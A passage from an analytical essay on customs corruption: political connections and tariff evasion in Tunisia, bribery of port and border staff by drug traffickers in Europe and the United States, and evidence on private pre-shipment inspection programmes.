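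The reform had opponents outside the IT department. Some inspectors went on strike repeatedly five to seven months after GasyNet took over. The three researchers who wrote for the World Bank also mention personal threats, and intimidation by politically connected firms that had lost their preferential treatment. They credit the customs managers who stood by the reform and the Ministry of Finance, which supported them. Without the ministry's support, a firm with enough influence could have had the reformers removed.

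### When the importer is the president's family

In Tunisia, some importers had that kind of influence. Rijkers, Baghdadi and Raballand (2017), in *Political Connections and Tariff Evasion*, studied firms that belonged to President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, his relatives and his in-laws. After protests drove Ben Ali from power in January 2011, the new authorities confiscated the family's businesses. The researchers used the list of confiscated firms to identify connected importers, which is normally hard to do while a ruler is in office. They could match 206 of the 662 listed firms to customs records. These 206 made up 0.7 percent of Tunisia's importers and brought in 2.3 percent of its imports.

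The researchers compared the exports to Tunisia that other countries reported with the imports that Tunisian customs recorded. If importers under-declare, reported exports should exceed recorded imports, especially when the tariff is high. The table shows their results as ratios of reported exports to recorded imports. A ratio slightly below 1 is normal, because import values include freight and insurance.

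| Main importer of the product | Tariff of 36 percent or more | Lower tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Ali family firms | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Other private firms serving the home market | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Exporters that paid no duty on their inputs | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| State-owned firms | 0.9 | 0.7 |

For high-tariff goods that the family dominated, other countries typically reported more than twice the value that Tunisian customs did. Most of the family's extra evasion came from declaring low prices. Firms of all kinds seem to have misreported quantities, and the study found no clear difference between them.

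Records of individual firms support this. On high-tariff goods, family firms declared prices about 8 percent below the average for firms in the same industry that imported the same product from the same country in the same year. On low-tariff goods, their declared prices were about the same as other firms'. A large firm's ability to bargain for better prices would not explain why the gap disappeared when there was little duty to save.

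Rijkers and colleagues also looked at firms that the state had sold. Declared prices fell by about 18 percent at the five firms the family bought and did not change at those sold to other owners. With so few firms, the result depends heavily on the statistical method. Under the stricter method, the fall is statistically significant only if the researchers leave out a firm that made heavy use of legal duty exemptions. The estimated fall is then more than 40 percent, but it is based on four firms.

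The study estimates the cost at $1.2 billion in import taxes between 2002 and 2009, beyond what other private firms would have evaded. The researchers call this conservative because it ignores smuggling and false quantities and covers less than half of the family's imports by value. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with the 8 percent price gap. At a 36 percent tariff, prices that low would save about 3 percent of the declared value in duty, so a $1.2 billion loss would require nearly $40 billion of imports. If that were 2.3 percent of the national total, Tunisia would have imported more than $1.5 trillion of goods in eight years, which is impossible for an economy of its size. Either a few heavily undervalued consignments accounted for most of the loss, or the estimate is too high.

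### Officials who were afraid to report

The family may not have needed to pay bribes. Former staff of the customs risk unit told the researchers that officials were less likely to report fraud by family firms, partly because they feared retaliation and harm to their careers. The firms also knew the criteria customs used to select cargo for checks, and changed their methods whenever customs introduced new controls. Tunisian customs scanned every container, but a scan does not show what an importer paid for the goods.

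Fear of this kind reverses the deal condition, because the inspector now risks the job by reporting the president's family rather than by taking a bribe. If the job rent is $30,000 and reporting a family firm carries a 20 percent chance of dismissal, reporting it costs the inspector $6,000 on average, and the firm need not offer anything. Doubling the job rent would double that cost, so higher pay, the standard protection against bribery, would make this inspector more obedient to the family.

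On average, the ruling family's firms faced the same tariffs as everyone else. Rijkers and colleagues suggest that the family had reason to evade tariffs rather than abolish them, because it benefited from high tariffs as long as its competitors had to pay them. International agreements may also have limited its ability to change the rates. Some connected firms could avoid tariffs legally. A company owned by Ben Ali's son-in-law was the main user of a scheme that let firms import goods for sale in Tunisia without paying import taxes, so it did not need inspectors to overlook those imports.

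Selective enforcement can hide this kind of capture. The World Bank summary of the Madagascar research warns that inspectors under pressure to find more fraud may concentrate on importers without political connections. Recorded fraud then rises, and the protected firms gain a larger advantage over their rivals.

### After the family fell

The gap between foreign and Tunisian price records narrowed after the revolution, most of all for high-tariff goods that the family had dominated, where it shrank by about a third. This supports the view that the low prices had depended on political protection. But for the same kind of goods, quantities appear to have been under-reported more. For products the family had not dominated, the overall gap in value widened by about 6 percent, which Rijkers and colleagues connect to a rise in informal trade with Libya and Algeria. They conclude that tariff evasion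 in Tunisia increased after the revolution.

The World Bank's *Tariff Evasion among Elites in Tunisia Reached US$1.2 Billion* (2015), a press release about the research, states that evasion declined among firms with ties to the old regime. The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers had customs records for individual firms only up to 2009. For later years they could see which products had narrower gaps, but not which firms were importing them. The fall of the Ben Ali family removed one reason for officials to accept a false price, but they still had the power to accept one, and other importers could still pay them to do so.

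## What happens when the cargo is worth far more than the gatekeeper earns?

Halving a 20% duty on a $50,000 container saves an importer $5,000. A drug trafficker has far more to share with a gatekeeper. The Guardian's *Cocaine, corruption and bribes* (2025) puts the price of a kilo of cocaine at $2,000 in Colombia and about $40,000 in Europe. A 400 kg load, which fills only a small part of a container, gains about $15 million in value between the two.

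Customs officials in the United States and north-western Europe earn far more than those at Maputo, and courts send corrupt ones to prison for years. The deal condition shows roughly how much that helps. Suppose dismissal would cost an official $600,000 in future pay, and the official would pay another $2.4 million to avoid a long prison sentence. With $3 million at stake and a 5 percent chance of getting caught, the official would want at least $158,000 for a favour. No importer would pay that to save $5,000 in duty, but the bribe is only about 1 percent of the gain on the cocaine. If the trafficker were willing to pay the whole gain, the state would have to catch more than 80 percent of corrupt officials to stop the deal.

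The amount the official stands to lose is invented, but any large amount leads to the same prediction: a well-paid service should have little bribery to avoid ordinary import duty and some to let drugs through. Jancsics (2019), in *Law enforcement corruption along the U.S. borders*, found roughly this pattern in 156 corruption cases at U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which staffs American border crossings and patrols the land between them. Drug smuggling made up 38 percent of the cases and people smuggling 34 percent. The rest were offences such as theft and misuse of government databases. None of the 156 cases involved a casual bribe from a traveller or a payment from an import firm.

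The absence of small bribes may partly reflect how CBP defines corruption. Jancsics notes that its internal affairs office does not count those two kinds of payment as border corruption, and his cases came from a list the agency kept. Bribery over duty may well persist in rich countries when the sums are large enough. In *Investigation Steamboat* (2026), the EU's public prosecutor, EPPO, announced the arrests of a customs official and two managers of firms that handle customs work, over a suspected fraud at Antwerp that cost about €11.3 million in import duties.

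### One insider can be enough

An importer who undervalues every shipment needs a lenient inspector every time, but a trafficker can make a fortune from one container. Gerrit G., a customs officer at Rotterdam, worked in the department that chose which containers to screen. According to Dutch News' *Corrupt customs officer jailed for 14 years* (2017), he removed his clients' containers from the selection in return for 7.5 percent of the value of the drugs. At least two containers he cleared in 2014 and 2015 held a total of 3,400 kg of cocaine. The Daily Herald's *Prison for corrupt Customs officer* reports that prosecutors estimated his proceeds at €3.5 million, and possibly much more.

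Gerrit G.'s rate was close to what importers paid at Maputo, which was 7 percent of the duty they saved. But Maputo's officials made a few hundred dollars per shipment, while he made millions.

At an American land crossing, one officer in each lane decides whether to search a vehicle. Jesse Garcia, an officer at the Tecate crossing in California, gave his shifts and lane assignments to smugglers linked to the Sinaloa Cartel, who sent their vehicles to him. He also used CBP's flexible rules on swapping duties to work in lanes where he was not scheduled. He admitted to helping bring in at least 270 kg of cocaine and 100 kg of fentanyl, and was sentenced to nine years in prison (HSToday, *Ex-CBP Officer Sentenced for Opening His Inspection Lane to Cartel Drug Smugglers*). A driver at a land crossing can reach a corrupt officer by joining the right queue, whereas brokers at Toamasina needed someone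 with access to the computer system to send their files to the right inspector.

Corrupt officers also have to do little to help drug smugglers. Jancsics found that customs officers in drug cases usually just failed to search a vehicle, whereas those who let people in illegally often had to enter false information in official records, which leaves much more evidence than a skipped search.

Traffickers may not need long to find a willing insider. Suppose 1 percent of the gatekeepers at a port would accept a bribe. A trafficker who approached 100 of them at random would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and approaching 300 would raise the chance to 95 percent. But any of the honest 99 percent might report the approach, so recruiters have good reason to choose carefully. Jancsics describes criminal groups that start with gifts and small favours, or look for officers with drug,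 alcohol or marital problems.

Some criminal groups try to place their own people in customs agencies. About 30 CBP applicants admitted in polygraph tests between 2006 and 2014 that Mexican cartels had sent them. Higher pay would do little to deter an infiltrator, who wants the job for the access it gives.

### Why traffickers approach dock workers and clerks

Dock workers at Durban took smaller bribes than customs officials at Maputo, partly because they often did not know what a container held. A cocaine trafficker can tell them what is inside. Smugglers have to find the right container among thousands and get the drugs out of the port unnoticed, and DW's *Risky business* (2026) reports that drivers, logistics specialists and IT staff can help with that. None of them has to clear the cargo, and a port has many more of them than customs officers who select containers for screening.

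This kind of access can become an ongoing service. Belgian prosecutors accuse Steven V., an Antwerp freight forwarder, of arranging legitimate cargo in which smugglers could hide drugs, and of providing containers into which corrupt dock workers could move the drugs. In intercepted messages, he and his intermediaries allegedly discussed a "subscription" of €100,000 a month to keep two such containers always available at one terminal, an arrangement that, if the allegation is true, came close to capture. Prosecutors link him to seven successful cocaine shipments and have asked for eight years in prison, according to Roel (2026), in *Antwerpse expediteur bood drugsmilieu "abonnement" van ton per maand aan*.

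In late October 2026, Belgian police arrested several dock workers and two managers who all worked at quay 1742. The investigation had already led to the seizure of more than 1.6 tonnes of cocaine in Belgium and abroad (Roel, 2026, *Havenmedewerkers en twee leidinggevenden opgepakt in onderzoek naar cocaïnesmokkel via Antwerpen*). Managers can be especially useful to traffickers because they can ignore what their staff do.

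Traffickers also recruit in the ports that cocaine leaves from or passes through. On 7 July 2026, Panamanian police carried out 37 searches and arrested 26 alleged workers from Balboa, a port on the Pacific side of the Panama Canal. The Maritime Executive's *Panama Arrest 26 Port Workers Aiding International Cocaine Trafficking* reports that investigators link the network to more than a tonne of cocaine intercepted in Australia and Europe. Balboa handled the equivalent of 2.6 million standard containers in 2025, so the drugs were a tiny fraction of its traffic.

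### Do the payments match the risk?

Some of the payments are surprisingly small for people who risk years in prison. Garcia received at least $10,000 for each vehicle. A port company employee took €10,000 in a scheme from 2020 and 2021 (Apostol (2026), *Dutch Hacker Sentenced to Seven Years for Rotterdam & Antwerp Port Cyberattacks*). The U.S. Department of Justice reports that a smuggling organisation paid an officer at El Paso, who got 51 months in prison, $4,000 for each person he let in. A Border Patrol agent in Arizona got six and a half years for a scheme from which he expected about $20,000 (U.S. Department of Justice (2025)).

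For an officer with $3 million at stake, a $10,000 bribe is worth taking only if the chance of being caught over that vehicle is below about 1 in 300. Garcia's co-defendant, Diego Bonillo, let through at least 15 vehicles between October 2023 and April 2024, when the scheme ended. He was sentenced to 15 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Customs and Border Protection Officer Sentenced for Allowing Drug-Laden Vehicles*. If the risk was about 1 in 15 per vehicle, $10,000 was enough only for someone who valued the job and their freedom at $140,000 or less.

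Officers may badly underestimate the risk, or care much more about money now than about prison later. Convicted officers may also be unusual, because those who judged the risk correctly are less likely to end up in court. The money does not always last, either. When a court sentenced Manuel Perez Jr., another former El Paso officer, to ten years for cocaine conspiracy, people smuggling and bribery, it waived a $300 fee because he could not pay it (KVIA's *10 years in federal prison for former CBP officer*).

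Traffickers can also try to lower their risk by bribing investigators. In 2021, police in Hamburg seized 16 tonnes of cocaine, Europe's largest seizure at the time. Authorities later charged the lead prosecutor with taking €5,000 a month from the gang to leak details of the investigation and warn suspects of arrests. When police raided the network, key suspects had already fled to Dubai. In an April 2025 report on his trial, the Guardian wrote that the prosecutor denied all the allegations. If the allegations are true, the gang paid him €60,000 a year, while the seized cocaine was worth hundreds of millions at European prices.

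### Payment and threats together

Gatekeepers cannot always refuse a bribe safely, although the deal condition assumes they can. In April 2025 a court jailed two Hamburg port workers for helping to move 480 kg of cocaine and for enabling an attack on a colleague who threatened the plot. The Guardian also reports that the port's security staff felt so threatened in 2024 that they asked for submachine guns.

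Threats can replace bribes at a port, as fear of the ruling family could in Tunisia. A worker who would lose $3 million if caught, and has a 5 percent chance of being caught, loses $150,000 on average by helping smugglers. If refusing seems likely to be just as bad for the worker, perhaps because the gang knows where the worker's family lives, the gang need not pay anything. Higher wages give workers more to lose if they are caught, but they don't make refusing safer.

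Gangs probably still pay workers they could simply threaten because a worker who has taken money cannot easily go to the police. The payment also gives the worker a reason to cooperate next time, while someone acting only out of fear may look for a way out. Later requests become harder to refuse because the gang can threaten exposure as well as violence. This makes it difficult to tell collusive from coercive corruption, since a worker may accept the first payment willingly and help with later loads out of fear.

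Reporting an approach early is therefore much safer than reporting after taking money. In 2024, Hamburg's authorities launched a campaign that asked port staff to stay away from smuggling and report what they noticed, and the mayor told them that this "protects yourself" (The Maritime Executive's *Hamburg Pleads With Port Workers to Say No to Drug Smugglers* (2024)). Reporting protects staff only if gangs do not find out who reported them, which is another reason leaks from investigators do so much damage.

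### How many gatekeepers take part?

The best figures on the share of staff involved come from the United States. *Border Security* (2012), a report by the government's auditor, GAO, counted 144 current or former CBP employees arrested or indicted for corruption between fiscal years 2005 and 2012. Courts had convicted 125 of them by October 2012. In 103 cases, the employee had helped others break the laws that CBP enforces, for example by letting drugs through.

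| Fiscal year | CBP staff | Arrested or indicted for corruption | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 42,409 | 27 | 1,600 |
| 2006 | 43,545 | 14 | 3,100 |
| 2007 | 47,606 | 8 | 6,000 |
| 2008 | 52,543 | 21 | 2,500 |
| 2009 | 58,600 | 29 | 2,000 |
| 2010 | 58,724 | 18 | 3,300 |
| 2011 | 59,820 | 15 | 4,000 |
| 2012 | 60,591 | 12 | 5,000 |

GAO describes this as less than 1 percent of the workforce a year, but the average is about 0.03 percent. Customs officers made up two-thirds of the cases Jancsics studied but only 54 percent of the staff in CBP's two main units, which makes sense if smugglers prefer to bring drugs through official crossings.

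Jancsics also found that 56 percent of the corrupt officers with five years' service or less had been involved in drug smuggling, compared with 27 percent of those who had served longer. He recommends closer attention to new recruits. But the comparison covers only corrupt officers, so it doesn't show whether new recruits were more likely to be corrupt.

CBP pays well by world standards, but its checks on its own staff had serious gaps. It spent about $166 million on integrity programmes in fiscal 2012, or roughly $2,700 per employee. But during its 2006–2010 hiring surge, it carried out few of the staff background checks required every five years and built up a backlog of 15,197. GAO also found that the agency did not record which screening tools had identified unsuitable applicants, so it could not tell which ones worked. Gigafact, a fact-checking site, reports that CBP had one internal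 investigator for every 188 front-line officers, compared with one for every 65 in the New York police.

### Does tighter inspection encourage bribery?

Jancsics argues that stricter border enforcement may increase corruption, because smugglers take less risk by bribing an officer than by facing a random inspection. *Catch-22* (2019), San Diego State University's summary of his study, makes this its main point.

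Better inspection makes a corrupt official more valuable to traffickers. Suppose a trafficker can replace a lost 400 kg load at the Colombian price of $800,000. If customs finds one load in ten, losses add about $90,000 to the cost of each load that arrives, so paying an official $158,000 to prevent them would cost more than it saved. If customs finds half the loads, losses add $800,000 per arrival, and the bribe is well worth paying. Better inspection also makes every load more expensive, which may discourage some shipments.

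Evidence that stricter enforcement leads to more corruption is limited. Jancsics did not compare periods of strict and loose enforcement, and the GAO figures give his argument little support. CBP grew by more than 40 percent between 2005 and 2012 while corruption arrests fell, although fewer arrests may only mean fewer investigations. *Corruption as a facilitator of drug trafficking in the port of Rotterdam* (Kassa and Costa, 2025) uses interviews and court cases to study the same problem in Europe. The Basel Institute on Governance's *How corruption helps drug traffickers adapt to strengthened border enforcement* (2025) cites it as evidence that corruption helps smugglers get around tighter controls.

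The evidence of displacement between ports is better. The Guardian reports that after the Netherlands spent €524 million on port security, gangs switched to ports in France, Spain, Portugal, Scandinavia and the Baltics. They also kept smuggling through the Netherlands, where customs seized nearly 24,500 kg of cocaine in 2025 (NL Times, *Customs seized nearly 24,500 kg of cocaine last year*, 2026). Cocaine costs about the same in Europe as it did ten years ago, so the seizures do not seem to have made it scarce.

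### How cases come to light

Intercepted messages were central to several of the European cases. The investigation of Steven V. began in January 2021, when a company reported a stolen container. It later arrived weighing 472 kg less than its papers stated, with two metres of empty space behind the doors. Police suspected cocaine but had no proof until investigators cracked Sky ECC, an encrypted messaging service popular with criminals. The allegations against the Hamburg prosecutor, who faced 14 counts of bribery, also emerged from Sky ECC messages, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2025).

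Colleagues expose other cases, or stop the smuggling before it succeeds. In September 2025, Hamburg dock workers noticed two men acting suspiciously. Customs arrested both and found more than 400 kg of cocaine (Sexton (2025), in *Germany*). In November 2026, a Malaysian border officer reported her superior to the police, who arrested the superior on suspicion of helping a foreign woman enter the country illegally (Malaysiakini's *Border agency chief confirms officer's arrest, hopes probe uncovers wider network* (2026)). Both cases depended on someone willing to speak up, and threats make people less likely to do so.

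American investigators also use tips and undercover officers. They received a tip about the El Paso officer in December 2022, filmed him escorting two people past inspection in February 2024, and sent undercover officers to him later that month. An officer at Laredo took money to let through what he thought was cocaine, which suggests an undercover operation there too (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former federal officer sentenced for smuggling aliens and receiving bribes from cartel*).

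Catching one load does not necessarily expose a bribed officer. In February 2022, Leonard George had agreed to let a vehicle through his lane in San Diego, but an alert forced a search, which found 100 kg of methamphetamine. He later let another vehicle through, and was eventually sentenced to 23 years (ABC News' *A former US border official who took bribes to admit drug-laden vehicles*). A seizure looks like a success for the inspection system, so an investigator may not ask why the smugglers chose that lane.

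### What prosecuted cases leave out

The cases that reach court are a biased sample. The Sky ECC cases over-represent people who used that service around 2020 and 2021, and gangs that communicated differently may have escaped notice. Officers who spend conspicuously are also easier to catch. Garcia bought a high-end car and co-owned a horse-racing business, but an officer who used bribes to pay off a mortgage might never attract attention.

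The number of corruption cases found depends heavily on how hard an agency looks for them. A Texas Observer investigation, summarised by InSight Crime, reported that the office overseeing CBP hoarded corruption cases, left them uninvestigated and often refused help from the FBI. Hamburg police told the Guardian that nobody had proven a case of bribed officers there in connection with port smuggling, but there may have been none or they may not have been found.

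Border staff are also sometimes wrongly accused. The Texas Tribune's *Border Corruption Cases Can Run off the Rails* (2016) describes prosecutions of American border staff that collapsed or ended in exoneration. Jancsics left out acquittals and dismissed charges, so his sample is a more reliable record of proven corruption but no better a guide to undetected corruption.

Arrest figures can't show how many employees are corrupt unless we also know how likely a corrupt employee is to be caught. GAO's count comes to 18 arrests or indictments a year. If a corrupt employee had a 10 percent chance of arrest each year, roughly 180 would have been active at any time, or one in 300 employees. If the chance was 2 percent, there would have been roughly 900, or one in 60. Even then, more than 98 percent of the staff would have been honest, but smugglers would have had hundreds of corrupt employees to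 work with.

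## Does hiring private inspectors help?

Governments that distrust their own customs officials can hire a private firm to check the quantity, value and tariff class of goods in the exporting country before they are shipped. This is called pre-shipment inspection (PSI). Yang, whose *Integrity for Hire* was the first study to measure the effect of PSI across many countries, counts 50 governments that had tried it by the end of 2000. A handful of European firms do the inspections. The largest is Société Générale de Surveillance (SGS) of Geneva, which ran the first programme.

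### What the firm does and what it leaves to customs

A finance ministry or central bank signs the contract with the inspection firm, often on the advice of an international lender. An importer who orders a $50,000 container of goods then notifies the firm's local office, and the firm sends an inspector to the exporter's premises or the port of departure. The firm reports its assessment to the importing government. Many programmes also require a seal that shows whether anyone has opened the container on the way.

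The fee is about 1 percent of the goods' value, or $500 for this container. Most firms set a minimum of around $250, so inspecting a $10,000 shipment costs 2.5 percent of its value. The government pays in most programmes, and the importer pays in a few. Governments often exempt small shipments, with a cut-off between $500 and $5,000.

Customs still collects the duty in nearly all programmes, so the finance ministry gets two records of each container, one from the firm and one from customs. If the firm reports $50,000 of goods in a 20 percent tariff class, the duty owed is $10,000. If customs collects only $5,000, the ministry can ask what happened to the rest. If the firm also collected the duty, the ministry would again have only one record.

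The private inspector's assessment raises the chance of detection in the deal condition without anyone reopening the container. It can also protect an honest importer, because an official who claims the goods are worth $70,000 has to dispute a documented value of $50,000.

Both benefits depend on officials using the assessments. Yang warns that a government may hire a firm only to satisfy its lenders and then ignore the firm's assessments. The senior officials who receive them may also lack the skill to use them.

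### Duties rose by 15 to 30 percent

Yang had data on 104 developing countries between 1980 and 2000, including import duties before and after inspection began for 19 of them. Countries that hired inspectors had been poorer and more corrupt in the early 1980s than those that did not, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. He instead compared each country's import duties after inspection began with their earlier level and trend, and with what happened in other countries in the same years.

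Duties were 15 to 30 percent higher in the first five years. The table converts his main estimates into percentages.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Rise in duties, first five years | Rise in duties, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Other tax revenue | 22% | 54% |
| Other tax revenue and the average tariff | 17% | 54% |
| The same two, in a more flexible way | 15% | 46% |
| Other tax revenue and changes of leadership | 33% | 38% |

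The adjustments are there because a government that hires inspectors may be making other reforms at the same time. A more honest or competent government should collect more of every tax. The estimated change in revenue from other taxes when inspection began was close to zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 17 percent to a rise of 21 percent, so this estimate alone rules out little. More reassuringly, the gain in duties barely changed when Yang adjusted for each country's other taxes. The average tariff did not change noticeably either.

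To account for reforms he could not observe, Yang assumed that big policy changes usually come with new people, so he looked at periods in which the national leader, the finance minister and the head of customs all stayed the same. Indonesia, for example, kept the same three people in those posts from 1984 to 1988, and its programme began in 1985. Within such periods, the estimated gain in the first five years was larger, at 33 percent, but less certain.

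This check is useful but not conclusive, because a minister can hire a Swiss firm and dismiss fifty corrupt officials in the same month, which makes the effects hard to separate. Yang also notes that leaders who are good at collecting duties may keep their jobs longer, which would make inspection look more effective than it is.

Importers seem to have declared their goods more honestly after inspection began. Yang compared import records with trading partners' export records, as Rijkers and colleagues later did for Tunisia. The share of partners' exports that appeared in the import records rose by about 7 percent in the first five years, and importers also seem to have put fewer goods in the wrong tariff class. Duties in this smaller sample rose by about 26 percent, so higher recorded values explain only part of the gain, unless the increase in values was concentrated in high-tariff goods.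 Only nine countries in this sample had data from before and after inspection began.

Yang puts much less weight on the larger gains in later years, because other taxes also began to rise at about that time and the improvement in recorded values had disappeared. If importers were hiding as much value as before while duties kept climbing, something other than inspection was probably raising duties.

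### When is the fee worth paying?

Yang's cost calculation uses his lowest estimate, a 15 percent rise in duty. For every $100 of imports, he assumes the firm inspects $90 and charges 90 cents. Customs collected $15.25 in duty before the programme, so the rise adds $2.29, about 2.6 times the fee.

That ratio depends heavily on tariffs. A country that collects only $5 of duty on $100 of imports would gain 75 cents from the same 15 percent rise, less than the fee. On Yang's assumptions, inspection pays for itself only where duties are at least 6 percent of the value of imports. The calculation leaves out any extra value added tax collected at the border as a result of honest valuations, which would strengthen the case for inspection. It also leaves out what importers and exporters lose while they wait for an inspector.

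A government could do better by inspecting only risky cargo, but then importers have somewhere else to go.

### The Philippines: evasion moves to uninspected goods

Between 1989 and 1992 the Philippines required inspection for only some categories of imports, which made up less than half of the total. In a separate article, *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (2008), Yang examined what happened as the government expanded inspection. Large amounts of imports shifted to the categories that inspectors did not check, and Yang could not reject that total duty evasion had stayed the same.

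The finding is an example of displacement, which Sequeira also looked for after Mozambique's tariff cut. That cut removed the reason to evade duty, whereas inspection in the Philippines made one method of evasion harder but left the duty in place, so an importer who owed $10,000 still had good reason to look for another method.

Exemptions for small shipments are one such route. If shipments under $5,000 are exempt, an importer can split the $50,000 order into 11 shipments of about $4,500 each. Even if the extra freight and paperwork cost $200 a shipment, the importer spends $2,200 to keep inspectors from detecting a $5,000 saving.

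Yang does not think the Philippine result contradicts his average for many countries, because most programmes covered far more of a country's imports, typically 80 to 90 percent where figures exist, and the Philippines itself extended inspection to nearly all imports in March 1992. That seems a fair explanation for evasion that depends on avoiding inspection, but it doesn't apply when an importer accepts the inspection and then bribes a customs official to ignore the result, since that official still decides how much duty to collect.

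### Why the results differ by country

Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga modelled the relationship between importers, customs and the inspection firm in *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* (2006) and concluded that, in theory, inspection can either raise or lower fraud.

Hiring private inspectors could reduce customs evasion or increase it, as an invented example shows. Customs officers working alone find 30 of every 100 false declarations. The government hires a firm whose assessments expose 40, and the officers keep searching, so together they find more than 40. In another country, where officers also found 30 on their own, the firm has poor information on clothing prices and exposes only 20. If the officers there leave the searching to the firm, more false declarations go undetected than before.

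Anson and colleagues' estimates also differ by country. Inspection appears to have reduced fraud in the Philippines, increased it in Argentina and made no significant difference in Indonesia. All three are among the 19 countries in Yang's average, so a gain of 15 to 30 percent is a poor forecast for any one government.

Their Philippine result looks more favourable than Yang's. The two studies may be compatible if fraud fell among inspected goods while other importers found ways around inspection, or if wider coverage after 1992 explains the better result. Either way, the Philippine evidence supports near-complete inspection more than a partial programme.

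Johnson's World Bank paper *Committing to civil service reform* (2001), which also relies on a model, offers a reason for the variation. Inspection makes it cheaper to catch evaders, which helps a finance ministry that can act on what it learns. Where customs is powerful and independent and the government can't push through other reforms, the fee only adds expense. Johnson therefore expects inspection to work best in countries whose customs service already performs fairly well.

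This is awkward for governments, because a country with an honest customs service has less need of a private firm. It also seems to conflict with Yang's data, in which the countries that hired inspectors were more corrupt than average and still collected more duty. But Yang's average could combine large gains in moderately corrupt countries with none in the most corrupt ones.

### Contracts that never end

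Mikuriya (2009), in *The evolution of customs valuation in the developing world*, studied private inspection in the Philippines, Kenya, Bangladesh and Togo, two of which had stopped using it by then. He found mixed results for both revenue and integrity, and little sign that the inspection firms had passed on skills or technology to customs. Several governments depended on expensive contracts for years. Only those that made a serious effort to reform customs directly improved it and ended the contract.

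Mikuriya's two main reasons are that governments had too little capacity to supervise the firms and that the firms had little interest in building up customs. If a firm trained customs officers to value goods themselves, it would no longer be needed. Ending a contract is also risky for a finance minister, since revenue might fall immediately while the benefits of a stronger customs service could take years to appear.

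A government could write training targets into the contract, but a ministry that struggles to check valuations will probably struggle to check training too. Mikuriya became head of the World Customs Organization, the international body for customs administrations, in the year he submitted the thesis, so he had a professional reason to prefer better customs services to private substitutes. His account of the incentives is still convincing, and it helps explain why a programme can pay for itself for five years without making customs any better at its job.

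### Who inspects the inspectors?

An inspector at an exporter's warehouse has the same kind of discretion as a customs officer at the port. If the inspector takes a bribe to report half the true value, the false assessment sent to the government matches the false declaration, and the fraud becomes harder to find than it was without inspection.

The argument for trusting a private inspection firm more than customs is that the firm has more to lose. A customs officer risks one job, while a firm with contracts in dozens of countries risks all of them if a scandal spreads. Yang describes hiring such a firm as buying its reputation for honesty. The firm therefore has a strong reason to police its own staff, provided that its clients read its assessments and notice when they are wrong.

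The firm's reputation gives less protection against bribes paid to win the inspection contract itself. A country that imports $10 billion of goods a year and has 90 percent of them inspected pays about $90 million in annual fees, or $450 million over five years. The incentive to bribe moves from the port to the ministry, where a firm could give a minister $10 million to win the contract, about 2 percent of its value, and then value every container correctly.

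Swiss authorities investigated an alleged deal of this kind in Pakistan. According to Yang's list of programmes, Pakistan used private inspectors from April 1990 to November 1991 and again from September 1994 to November 1997. Investigators suspected that SGS and Cotecna, both of Geneva, had paid commissions for the 1994 contracts that benefited the prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, and her husband, Asif Ali Zardari. Bhutto and Zardari denied wrongdoing.

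In 2003 a Geneva magistrate convicted the couple in absentia of money laundering, but they appealed and the verdict did not stand. Geneva's chief prosecutor closed the case in 2008, after Pakistan's government had withdrawn from it. Pakistan's Supreme Court later ordered the government to ask Switzerland to reopen the proceedings, and Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani lost office in 2012 for refusing. His successor's government made the request, but the Swiss declined in 2013 because too much time had passed.

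The proceedings therefore ended without a final verdict on whether anyone had sold the contracts. They also exposed a practical problem for foreign prosecutors, who need evidence and cooperation from the country that awarded the contract, where the suspects or their allies may be in power.

### Why governments gave up pre-shipment inspection

Governments first used preshipment inspection (PSI) to stop importers from overstating prices, which let them move money abroad despite currency controls. As governments lifted those controls in the 1980s and 1990s, the inspection firms began looking for understated prices instead. Mikuriya reports that the number of governments using inspection for customs purposes rose from 27 in 1993 to 41 in 2001. By 2008, only 14 still had a traditional contract.

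World Trade Organization (WTO) rules explain part of the fall. The WTO agreement on customs valuation generally requires customs to start from the price the importer actually paid. As developing countries began to apply it around 2000, they could no longer charge duty on the price that the inspection firm certified. They could use that price only to check whether the declared one was believable, which made the firm's service much less useful for the same fee.

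Lenders also became more cautious, and firms moved into other services. Seventeen customs administrations paid firms in 2008 to select risky cargo or inspect goods on arrival. Madagascar first hired private inspectors in 1989, and IT staff later hid declarations from the outside firm at Toamasina.

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, goes further by forbidding members to require pre-shipment inspection for tariff classification or customs valuation. It only encourages them not to introduce new requirements for other kinds of pre-shipment inspection. Developing countries could delay some of their obligations. A government may still hire a private firm to scan containers, score risks or check goods after they arrive.

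The ban covers the arrangement that Yang found cost-effective, but his estimates don't show that the ban costs poor countries 15 to 30 percent of their duties. They come from years when tariffs were higher and customs did not yet have to give declared prices so much weight.

### Indonesia in 1985 and again in 2026

Indonesia ran the world's first private inspection programme from April 1985 to April 1997, with SGS as the inspector. Surveys that Yang cites found that goods cleared customs much faster. Anson and colleagues found that fraud did not change significantly. The two findings are compatible because an independent assessment makes coercive corruption harder, but an importer and official who collude can still agree to ignore it.

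The idea of handing the work to SGS returned with the bribery case against the logistics firm Blueray Cargo. In June 2026 the customs director general was mentioned in court, and President Prabowo Subianto called for sweeping reform of the service. The finance minister, Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa, said the government would not suspend the director general without clearer evidence, according to The Jakarta Post. In early July the president gave Purbaya until September to fix customs (CNN Indonesia, *Prabowo Beri Purbaya Waktu hingga September untuk Benahi Bea Cukai*, 2026).

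On 10 July a court sentenced Blueray's owner, John Field, to two years in prison. Shangbao Indonesia's *印尼货运公司Blueray老板被判两年监禁* (2026) reports that the judges found he and two managers had paid officials Rp 91.77 billion, close to the sum investigators had alleged. *Hakim Ungkap Setoran Rutin Bos Blueray ke Pejabat Bea Cukai* (Simanjuntak, 2026) reports that the judges also described regular payments to several officials, including Rp 3 billion a month (about $180,000) to the director general. The director general was not a defendant in that trial, so the ruling did not convict him.

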